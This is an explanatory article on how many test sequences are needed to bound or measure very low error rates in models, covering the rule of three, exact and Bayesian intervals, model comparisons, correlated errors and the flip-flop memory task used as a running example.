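# Measuring rare errors: how many test sequences a low error rate needs, on typical inputs and in the tails

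## Rare errors and the flip-flop task

In machine learning, a rare error is a wrong output that a model produces on only a small fraction of its inputs, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. Developers usually estimate a model's error rate by running it on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, and counting the wrong answers. This works well for common errors but can miss rare ones entirely, because a model may answer every held-out example correctly and still go wrong on inputs that the test set doesn't contain.

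The *task distribution* gives the probability of each possible input to a task. An *in-distribution test* takes its inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A *tail* is a group of inputs that are possible but rare under the task distribution. A *scored prediction* is one model output that the tester marks right or wrong, and a single test input can hold many of them. The *error rate* is the probability that a scored prediction is wrong for inputs from a named distribution, since the same model can have very different error rates on typical inputs and on a tail. A *glitch* is a sporadic wrong answer on a task that the model otherwise performs correctly, and the glitch rate is the error rate on that task.

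### How a perfect score can hide errors

A model's error rate over a whole task distribution is the average of its error rates on each group of inputs, weighted by each group's share of the inputs. Suppose a tail makes up one input in 10,000, and the model gets half of those inputs wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is then 0.00005. A test of 1,000 independent inputs contains nothing from the tail with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Even when the test includes tail inputs, the model sometimes gets them all right, so its chance of a perfect score is about 95%. A perfect score therefore provides almost no information about the model's error rate on the tail.

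*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical, widely used chat model for which one prompt in a hundred million makes it likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

The same arithmetic can mislead researchers who study rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which examines how models behave when a tool fails at random at a chosen rate, includes an example from its own first analysis. At each of the three lowest failure rates (0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001), the experiment had 30 cells with at most 50 trials per cell, and all 90 cells recorded zero failures. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials at rate p is (1-p)^n, so about 88 of the 90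 cells would be expected to have none anyway. The paper calls a zero that comes from the sample size alone an "empty-tail artifact".

Averaging can also hide failures that the test set does contain. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "hidden stratification", in which a model does very well on average but consistently fails on a small subgroup. Its example is a medical imaging model with high overall accuracy that misses a rare but aggressive kind of cancer. The tester can find such failures by scoring the subgroups separately. If the test set has no examples from a tail, the tester has to collect some first.

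### How small error rates compound

An error rate of one in ten thousand matters a good deal when a task has many steps and a single wrong step spoils the result. If a model errs independently with probability p at each of T steps, the chance of at least one error is 1-(1-p)^T. For p = 0.0001, that chance is about 9.5% over 1,000 steps, about 63% over 10,000, and above 99.99% over 100,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a task can have before the chance of success falls below a level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(1-p), where p is the error rate. For a 50% chance of success, this is roughly 0.69/p, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the model can finish, even when the change in accuracy, such as from 99.98% to 99.99%, is far too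 small for an ordinary test to detect.

The formula rests on strong assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state: the error rate is constant, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the constant error rate for text. At a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word), only about 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors, yet language models write coherent texts of many pages. Its explanation is that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, while the rest are close to certain. If so, errors still compound, but T should count only the key tokens and p should be the error rate on those.

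Errors that depend on one another are harder to account for. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the independent formula "only a baseline" and replace it with a more general one. For each step, they take the chance of an error given that no earlier step had one, and subtract it from one. The product of these results is the chance of a clean run, which therefore depends only on the error rate in runs that are still clean. An error that makes the next step harder doesn't lower this chance, because it has already spoiled the run. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) nevertheless gives this effect as its reason for treating such figures as upper bounds, including its success rate of about 36% for a puzzle of 1,023 steps at an error rate of 0.001. If 0.001 is an average over all steps, clustering raises the chance of a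 clean run. For instance, if the errors in the 10,000-step example came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, the chance of at least one error would be about 10% instead of 63%.

There is some evidence on how error rates actually move. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running sum. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. A constant accuracy of 99% would have carried it to turn 69. The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, but accuracy had dropped there even when every earlier answer was correct. It is this second effect, the loss over a long but correct history,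 that lowers the chance of a clean run. (These models answered without writing out any reasoning first; models that did reason first were not affected by earlier mistakes.)

In other tasks, errors can be corrected. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Raising the chance of recovery from zero to 25% per step raises the probability of avoiding an irreversible error for 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that 1-(1-p)^T can be far from the failure rate of a system that checks its own work.

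### The flip-flop language

To study rare errors in a controlled way, a tester wants a task with an exact answer key and a tail of adjustable size. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a task. It requires only remembering one bit, and is named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

A flip-flop string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit (0 or 1). There are three instructions:

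- w (write) stores the bit that follows it.
- i (ignore) leaves the stored bit as it was, whatever bit follows.
- r (read) asks for the stored bit, so the bit that follows must equal the one after the most recent w.

The string "w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0" works out as follows.

| Instruction and bit | What happens | Stored bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| w 1 | 1 goes into memory | 1 |
| i 0 | nothing | 1 |
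| i 0 | nothing | 1 |
| r 1 | the bit must match the memory | 1 |
| w 0 | 0 replaces 1 | 0 |
| i 1 | nothing | 0 |
| r 0 | the bit must match the memory | 0 |

A model that copied the nearest earlier bit would get both reads wrong. The bits after w and i are coin flips, which no model can predict, so in their main experiments Liu and colleagues score only the bit after each r. A model that guesses at these scored predictions has an error rate of 50%. For each prediction the model receives the true string up to that point, so a wrong answer at one read never enters the input for the next. This removes the feedback that Sinha and colleagues found in their running sums.

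The task is small, but many larger tasks depend on the same operation. Carrying a digit in an addition, keeping track of a variable in a program and skipping irrelevant text all require a system to hold on to a value until something replaces it. Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem in algebra, due to Krohn and Rhodes, which implies that flip-flops connected in layers can simulate a wide class of simple machines. They count any accuracy below 100% as a failure, because a larger computation may use the operation many times and the errors would compound. The Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can in principle solve the task exactly with two layers. Flip-flop tests are still in use. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for comparing model architectures, includes a version with values other than 0 and 1 and inputs of 111 tokens.

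### FFL(p) and its tails

The language defines which strings are valid, but a task distribution must also give each string a probability. Liu and colleagues call their distribution FFL(p), where p is the probability of an ignore instruction, not an error rate. Every string has 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. The first instruction is always a write, so that there is something to remember, and the last is always a read. The other 254 are chosen independently, each being an ignore with probability p and otherwise equally likely to be a write or a read. The bits after writes and ignores are fair coin flips.

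The standard training distribution is FFL(0.8), with 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. It can produce any valid string of this length, but a typical one has about 203 ignores among its 254 free instructions, with a standard deviation of about 6. Strings from FFL(0.98) have about 249 ignores and make up the *sparse tail*, where the model must often remember the bit over a long gap. Strings from FFL(0.1) have about 25 and make up the *dense tail*, where writes and reads are frequent and the stored bit keeps changing. In practice, no feasible number of samples from FFL(0.8) would include a string of either kind.

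For testing, Liu and colleagues fixed three sets and used the same ones for every model:

| Test set | Distribution | Sequences | Reads | Expected reads per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | FFL(0.8) | 1,000 | 26,508 | 26.4 |
| Sparse tail | FFL(0.98) | 100,000 | 353,875 | 3.5 |
| Dense tail | FFL(0.1) | 3,000 | 345,781 | 115.3 |

The last column follows from the definition. Each sequence ends with one certain read, and each of the other 254 instructions is a read with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.45. That gives an average of 1 + 25.4 = 26.4 reads for FFL(0.8), 1 + 2.54 = 3.54 for FFL(0.98) and 1 + 114.3 = 115.3 for FFL(0.1). Multiplying these averages by the number of sequences gives totals within half a percent of the actual counts.

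They also explain why the sparse set has 33 times as many sequences as the dense set and yet almost the same number of reads. A sparse sequence is mostly ignores and yields only three or four scored predictions, whereas a dense one yields more than a hundred. Had the researchers used 3,000 sequences for both, the sparse set would have held only about 10,600 reads. (In the body of the paper they give the sparse sample as more than 300,000 sequences. The appendix has 100,000, and the read count fits the appendix.)

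It follows from the same definition that the in-distribution set contains very few of the long gaps that make the sparse tail difficult. A read's write lies at least 100 instructions back only if none of the 99 instructions just before the read is a write. Under FFL(0.8) the probability of this is 0.9^99, about 3 in 100,000, and only reads in the later part of a sequence have enough instructions before them. The expected number of such cases is about 0.5 among the 26,508 reads of the in-distribution set, compared with about 94,000 in the sparse set. A model could fail on all gaps this long and still have a good chance of a perfect score on the in-distribution set, which nearly all the models that Liu and colleagues trained achieved.

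The publicly released test sets differ in size from the paper's, with 16,000 sequences from FFL(0.8), 160,000 from FFL(0.98) and 4,000 from FFL(0.1). By the same calculation, these hold about 422,000, 566,000 and 461,000 reads, so error counts on them are not directly comparable with the paper's. Liu and colleagues report 16 million training sequences, but SynthSeq's *flipflop*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, lists 1.6 million.

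## How many independent tests a low error rate needs

How much a tester can learn from a perfect score depends on the question. Showing that an error rate is below some limit takes far fewer tests than measuring the rate, and comparing two models is a separate problem. The table gives the number of tests needed for a rate of 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 scored predictions.

| Aim | Tests needed |
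|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 0.0001, if no errors occur | about 30,000 |
| Show the same, if three errors occur | about 77,500 |
| Measure a rate of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% | about 1,000,000 |
| Tell a rate of 0.0001 from a rate of 0.00005 | about 471,000 for each model |

These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that each has the same chance p of an error whatever happened in the others. Reads from the same flip-flop sequence may not be independent, in which case they are equivalent to fewer independent tests than the number of reads.

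### After a test with no errors

If the error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1-p)^n. The upper bound on p after such a result is the highest error rate for which this probability is at least some cut-off, usually 5%. Setting (1-p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1-p). Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly -3, and ln(1-p) is close to -p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Conversely, n tests without an error give an upper bound of about 3/n.

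Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, and by n = 1,000 the relative difference is only 0.3%.

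The exact formula gives 2,995 clean tests for a bound of 0.001, 29,956 for 0.0001 and 299,572 for 0.00001. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln(0.01) is about -4.6. Many statistical programs default to a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. The upper end of that interval after no errors is about 3.7/n.

For the flip-flop task, if a model makes no errors on the 26,508 in-distribution reads, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.00011, or one in 8,800, provided the reads can be treated as independent. A model that failed on every gap of 100 instructions or more would have an overall error rate of about 0.00002 on those inputs, well below the bound. No errors on the 353,875 reads of the sparse set would give a bound of one in 118,000, but only for sequences from FFL(0.98), because a bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs.

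The 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a test with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed before the test.

### After a few errors

The same reasoning works when some errors do occur. After k errors in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability 5%:

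Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n,i) p^i (1-p)^(n-i) = 0.05

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The bound is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934), and the rule of three is its special case for k = 0. When errors are rare, the bound is very nearly a fixed number divided by n.

| Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Tests needed for a bound of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
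| 0 | 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 3 | 3/n | 7.75/n | 77,500 |
| 10 | 10/n | 16.96/n | 169,600 |

A single error therefore raises the number of tests needed by more than half. The bound moves closer to the observed rate as errors accumulate, from 4.7 times that rate after one error to 1.7 times after ten.

A model can be good enough and still fail the test. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 and the model's true rate is half of that. The chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 tests is then only about 22%. A plan that allows up to 12 errors in about 194,000 tests gives the same protection against a bad model and passes this one about 82% of the time. The tester has to choose such a plan in advance, because checking the bound after every test and stopping as soon as it drops below the limit gives a model that should fail more than a 5% chance of passing. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li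 and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test in stages that widens the intervals to allow for the repeated checks.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes using one-sided bounds of this kind to decide whether a system passes. A system that reads invoices or bank statements would have to keep the upper bound for critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, below a preset limit, however high its average score. The proposal is theoretical and comes with no test results.

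### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Most error bars for language models rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For an observed error rate q in n tests, the 95% interval is q ± 1.96 √(q(1-q)/n). If the model answers all twenty of twenty tests correctly, q is zero and the interval has zero width, even though twenty correct answers don't prove that the model never errs.

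Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They also simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results, also contained it less often than their nominal rate. When a test finds no errors, every resample has no errors either. A medical paper, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), had already warned that the common approximations don't apply when a study finds no adverse events.

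The normal approximation may be adequate with a few hundred questions when a model gets a fair share of them wrong, but when errors are rare, even 10,000 tests can be too few. At a true error rate of 0.0001, 10,000 tests produce one error on average and none at all 37% of the time. When there are no errors, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains it only about 63% of the time. The approximation's accuracy depends on the number of errors, not the number of tests. Even with ten errors, it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 15.2/n, while the exact bound is 16.96/n.

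Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, and consider Clopper-Pearson needlessly wide. But Clopper-Pearson seems safer for an upper limit on a very low error rate. After a test with no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, and a model with an error rate just above that would produce no errors 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. The simulations provide little evidence about this case, because they average over all accuracies and include very few nearly perfect models.

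### Measuring the rate itself

An upper bound of 0.0001 is compatible with a true rate of 0.00009 and also with zero. To measure the rate, the tester has to see errors. The number of errors in n tests has a mean of np and, when p is small, a standard deviation of about √(np). The standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is therefore 1/√(np). Setting this equal to the desired relative precision r gives

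n ≈ 1/(p r²)

Estimating an error rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes ten million tests, about 33 times as many as the rule of three requires for an upper bound at the same rate. The relative standard error depends only on the expected number of errors. It is 50% for 4 errors, 10% for 100, and 1% for 10,000. The estimate falls within one standard error of the true rate about 68% of the time. Getting within 10% of the true rate with a probability of 95% takes 3.84 times as many tests, or about 38 million.

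The tester doesn't know p beforehand, and so cannot calculate n. One solution is to keep testing until a fixed number of errors has occurred. Stopping at 100 errors gives a precision of about 10% at any low rate, and takes 100/p tests on average.

Benchmarks more often aim at an absolute precision, such as one percentage point. This is useless for rare errors, since rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 are both within one point of zero. A useful target has to be much finer. If the tester knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, *Cer-Eval* proves that the number of tests needed grows roughly as one over the square of the permitted error. Estimating a rate of 0.00001 to within 10%, or 0.000001, would then take on the order of a trillion tests. The figure drops to ten million because nearly all the results are the same, so their variance is very low.

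### Comparing two models

When a developer changes a model and wants to know whether it now makes fewer errors, the tester has to distinguish two rates, p₁ and p₂. If each model gets its own independent tests, the number for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1-p₁) + p₂(1-p₂)] / (p₁-p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 the result is about 471,000 tests per model, in which the worse model would make about 47 errors and the better one about 24. The same formula reproduces the 4,670 prompts per model that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives for telling 1% from 0.5%. (Red-teaming is the practice of trying to provoke harmful outputs.)

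Smaller improvements take many more tests to detect. Detecting a reduction of only 10%, from 0.0001 to 0.00009, would take about 15 million tests per model. A tenfold reduction would take about 107,000, but that figure is rough because we would expect the better model to make only one error.

Testing both models on the same items can reduce these numbers. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between them, so the bracket in the formula becomes approximately the disagreement rate d, the share of items on which exactly one model errs. If the two models fail on unrelated items, d is close to p₁ + p₂, and using the same items does not reduce the number needed. If half of the better model's errors are also errors of the worse one, the example needs about 314,000 items instead of 471,000. If all of them are, it needs about 157,000, which is the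 minimum because d cannot be smaller than the difference between the two error rates.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much the overlap reduces the number of test items needed. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and developers often claim that the compressed model performs as well as the original. In the median of 1,707 comparisons on public benchmarks, the two models disagreed on 12% of items. At that rate, showing that their accuracies are within two percentage points takes 1,855 shared items by Singh's formula, compared with 7,722 for separate tests. The reduction ranged from a factor of 2.3 on one benchmark to 14.7 on another. (Singh's formula is meant to give 80% power but gives only 60%, because showing equivalence requires passing two one-sided tests. Correcting this raises all the item counts by about 39% and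 leaves the ratios unchanged.) These are tests of equivalence on benchmarks where errors are common, so the ratios don't carry over to rare errors.

Two models with the same error count may make different errors. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it answered a different set of items correctly.

When errors are rare, the two models may disagree on only a handful of items, and a direct count is then better than the formula. If the two error rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to count against either model. The two-sided probability that all the disagreements count against the same model would then be 2/32, or 6%, for five disagreements and 3% for six. A shared test with fewer than six disagreements therefore cannot reach the 5% significance level, however many items it contains.

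### Bounds that use prior beliefs

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the error rate before the test. The results update the prior to a posterior distribution, from which the tester can calculate a value that the rate has a 95% probability of being below. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k errors in n tests, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n - k, so the prior works like an earlier test with a errors and b correct answers.

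Two common priors are supposed to express no particular opinion. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) makes all error rates equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 1. For rare errors they give these 95% upper bounds:

| Errors | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.92/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 3.91/n |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 16.34/n |

The uniform prior nearly reproduces the Clopper-Pearson bound. When there are no errors, the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower: 30,000 tests without an error give 0.0001 under the uniform prior and 0.000064 under the Jeffreys prior. After ten errors, the choice of prior hardly matters. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that neither prior is neutral when there are no errors to outweigh it. Both priors assign a probability of one half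 to error rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a system that normally works.

Winkler and colleagues argue for basing the prior on what is known. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible on X-rays) and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

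That is a sixteenfold reduction from a prior that supposedly counts for only 28 patients, and most of it comes from the prior's shape. The fitted beta distribution has a = 0.042, which puts so much weight near zero that, before any patient has received the agent, the rate has about a two-thirds chance of being below one in a million. A tester asked directly might not agree with that. Anyone who reports a Bayesian bound after a test with no errors should state the prior and also give the bound without it.

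Unlike an upper bound, the posterior gives the probability that a model with n clean tests will also pass the next n. Under the uniform prior, this probability is (n+1)/(2n+1), or about one half. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is about 71%. A million correct answers are therefore weak grounds for expecting a million more, unless the tester has other reasons for confidence.

An apparently cautious upper bound can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for a rare genetic disorder that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before the newborn daughter of one of them became the first to test positive. Using the rule of three for the false positive rate understates her chance of having the disorder, putting it at about 2%, whereas the posterior mean, with a prior based on medical advice, gives about 5%.

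### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur asks how far a test result should change a tester's mind. Suppose that the error rate is either p, which is too high, or rp, which is acceptable, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean result in n tests has probability (1-p)^n in the first case and (1-rp)^n in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the result multiplies the odds that the rate is the higher one:

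L₀ = [(1-p)/(1-rp)]^n ≈ e^(-np(1-r))

As p falls with n fixed, L₀ approaches 1 and the clean result stops being evidence either way. Exactly one error gives a ratio of

L₁ = (1/r) × [(1-p)/(1-rp)]^(n-1)

which approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, one error on a test of very rare failures doubles the odds of the higher rate, however large or small the test is.

One of Kaur's rows has 520 prompts, a higher rate of 0.001 and a lower rate of 0.0005. A result with no errors multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.771, and a result with one error multiplies them by 2 × (0.999/0.9995)^519 = 1.543. In bits (base-2 logarithms), which Kaur uses, these are shifts of 0.375 toward the lower rate and 0.625 toward the higher rate, and they match the published row. A tester who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability would give it 44% after no errors and 61% after one error. The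 table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Higher rate (lower rate is half) | Belief in higher rate after no errors in 520 | After one error in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.0001 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.00001 | 49.9% | 67% |

A clean result and a single error are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when np(1-r) is half of ln(1/r). Solving for p gives a crossing rate of ln(1/r)/(2n(1-r)), which is 0.00133 for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. A single error is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate and weaker above it. Above twice the crossing rate, even a single error favors the lower rate, because more errors would be expected at the higher rate. This is the case in the top row of the table, where both results are reassuring.

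The formula also gives the number of clean tests needed to change the odds by a chosen factor. With r = 0.5, a tenfold change takes about 46,000 tests when the higher rate is 0.0001 and 460,000 when it is 0.00001. If the higher rate is below 0.000014, 100,000 clean tests are not enough to halve the odds. Kaur suggests choosing the factor by comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the tester starts from even odds, the clean result has to change the odds by a factor of 100. That takes about 92,000 tests when the higher rate is 0.0001.

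These numbers are higher than the rule of three would suggest because it takes more tests to distinguish an error rate of p from a rate of p/2 than from a rate of zero. Running 3/p tests without an error cuts the odds of a rate of p by a factor of 20 relative to a rate of zero, but only by a factor of about 4.5 relative to a rate of p/2.

The argument assumes that the trials are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. The rule partly determines p because it defines what counts as a failure. A stricter scorer that also counts borderline outputs will raise the rate, perhaps enough for a feasible test to measure it. The crossing rate also depends on r, though not strongly. With 520 prompts, it is about 0.0025 for r = 0.1 and 0.0010 for r = 0.9. A single failure is only modest evidence when both of the rates being compared allow failures. If the claim is that the model can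 never produce a certain output, one reproducible example refutes it.

Kaur extends the formula to methods that actively look for failures. In this version, p is the chance that the method succeeds against a bad model, and rp is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One attempt is a whole campaign of related prompts. With illustrative chances of 90% and 10%, a single unsuccessful attempt would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, at failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. If both chances were 90%, it would provide none.

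### Whether testing alone can establish very low rates

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

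They also examine whether a record of past repairs could replace some of the testing. Developers test a program until it fails, correct the fault and repeat. A reliability growth model then extrapolates the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six repairs. A flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, it would take 23 repairs to reach that rate, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

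Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also warn that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they say the requirement of fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour was their immediate reason for writing the 1993 paper. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still thought it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software goes into operation.

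The obstacle, however, is the time and cost of each test, which vary enormously. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing before the first expected failure, and one that receives an input a month would need only 16 days. They set such systems aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Neither objection applies to the flip-flop task, where the answer key is exact and a computer can apply it immediately. Bounding the error rate at one in a billion would take three billion reads without an error. If reads count as independent, that is about 114 million sequences from FFL(0.8), or seven times the 16 million that Liu and colleagues report using for training. This is a lot for a one-bit memory task but still possible,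 though it would not be if a person had to judge every answer.

The main reply to the infeasibility argument is that testers rarely have to rely on tests alone. If prior evidence is equivalent to b correct answers, the rule of three changes from 3/n to about 3/(n+b), so sound prior evidence replaces tests one for one. But to claim an error rate below one in a billion after a million clean tests, a tester needs prior evidence equivalent to almost three billion more clean tests, and the claim then depends almost entirely on that evidence.

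Knowing a system's structure can save many more tests. Suppose a proof rules out errors everywhere except in a tail that makes up one input in 10,000. To show that the overall error rate is below one in a million, the tester only has to show a rate below 1% within the tail. That takes 299 error-free tests from the tail instead of about three million from the whole distribution. Without such a proof, the savings are smaller. *Cer-Eval* divides inputs into groups as the test proceeds and concentrates on the groups with the most uncertain results. With this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, needed 20% to 40% fewer tests on three standard benchmarks.

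However, the structural knowledge also needs support. Butler and Finelli discuss the common practice of having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can still work if another fails. If two versions each failed on one input in 100,000, and did so independently, they would fail together on only one in ten billion, and 300,000 clean tests of each would be enough to support that figure. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent, and confirming that by experiment at such low rates would take as much testing as the method was supposed to avoid.

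## What counts as one test, and what a faulty answer key does

All the sample sizes above assume that the tests are independent and that the marking is always right. For the flip-flop task, independence is the doubtful assumption. Liu and colleagues generated the 3,000 sequences of the dense test set independently, so the set provides at least 3,000 independent tests, but possibly far fewer than its 345,781 reads.

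Reads in one sequence share a context. When no write comes between two reads, both should return the same bit, and a model that uses the wrong write for one will probably do the same for the other. In a dense sequence, about half of all neighboring reads have no write between them, because reads and writes are equally frequent.

### The design effect

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. Suppose that each sequence has m scored predictions, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors on any two of them. If one prediction has variance v, the number of errors in a sequence has variance mv + m(m-1)ρv, whereas independent predictions would give mv. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

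1 + (m-1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of predictions divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. If ρ is 0, each prediction counts as one test. If ρ is 1, the predictions in a sequence are either all right or all wrong, so the whole sequence counts as one test.

If one read is wrong, the probability that another read in the same sequence is also wrong is p + ρ(1-p), which is close to ρ when p is small. For example, with an error rate of 0.0001 and a correlation ρ of 0.05, one wrong read raises the chance of an error at any other read in the sequence from 0.01% to about 5%. The table shows how this correlation, which is only an assumption, would affect the three test sets.

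| Test set | Reads | Reads per sequence | Design effect at ρ = 0.05 | Effective number of reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 26,508 | 26.5 | 2.28 | 11,650 |
| Sparse tail | 353,875 | 3.5 | 1.13 | 314,000 |
| Dense tail | 345,781 | 115.3 | 6.71 | 51,500 |

At this correlation, the sparse set is worth six times as many independent tests as the dense set. (The formula assumes that all sequences have the same number of reads. Allowing for the variation in the sparse set lowers its effective number to about 304,000.)

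Lengthening the sequences helps only up to a limit, because a sequence of m reads counts as m/(1+(m-1)ρ) independent reads, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.05, a dense sequence with 115 reads counts as about 17 independent reads, and one with a million reads would count as about 20. To match 345,781 independent reads, the tester would need about 20,000 dense sequences of 115 reads instead of 3,000.

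### Error rates per read and per sequence

If a model makes no errors on the dense set, the rule of three gives two bounds, depending on what counts as one test. Treating the reads as independent tests gives a bound of 3/345,781, or about 0.0000087, on the share of bits that the model retrieves wrongly. Treating each sequence as one test, which fails if any of its reads is wrong, gives a bound of 3/3,000, or 0.001, on the chance of at least one error in a task of this length. The per-sequence rate is more useful when a single mistake spoils the result.

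The two bounds are consistent if errors are independent, since 115 reads with an error chance of 0.0000087 each have a combined chance of about 0.001. But only the per-sequence bound holds regardless of how errors cluster. If a model fails on every read in one sequence out of 2,000 and makes no other errors, a test of 3,000 sequences has a 22% chance of including none of the bad sequences. The tester would then report a bound of 0.0000087 per read, although the true rate is 0.0005, more than 50 times higher.

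A tester who knows nothing about the clustering can therefore only claim that the per-read rate on the dense set is below about 0.001 as well. If the tester assumes ρ = 0.05, the bound is 3/51,500, or 0.000058. This is slightly cautious, because the bound would be 0.00005 if all the errors came from a few bad sequences in which the model got 5% of the reads wrong. Whether the tester counts reads or sequences matters much less for the sparse set, where the bounds are 0.0000085 per read and 0.00003 per sequence.

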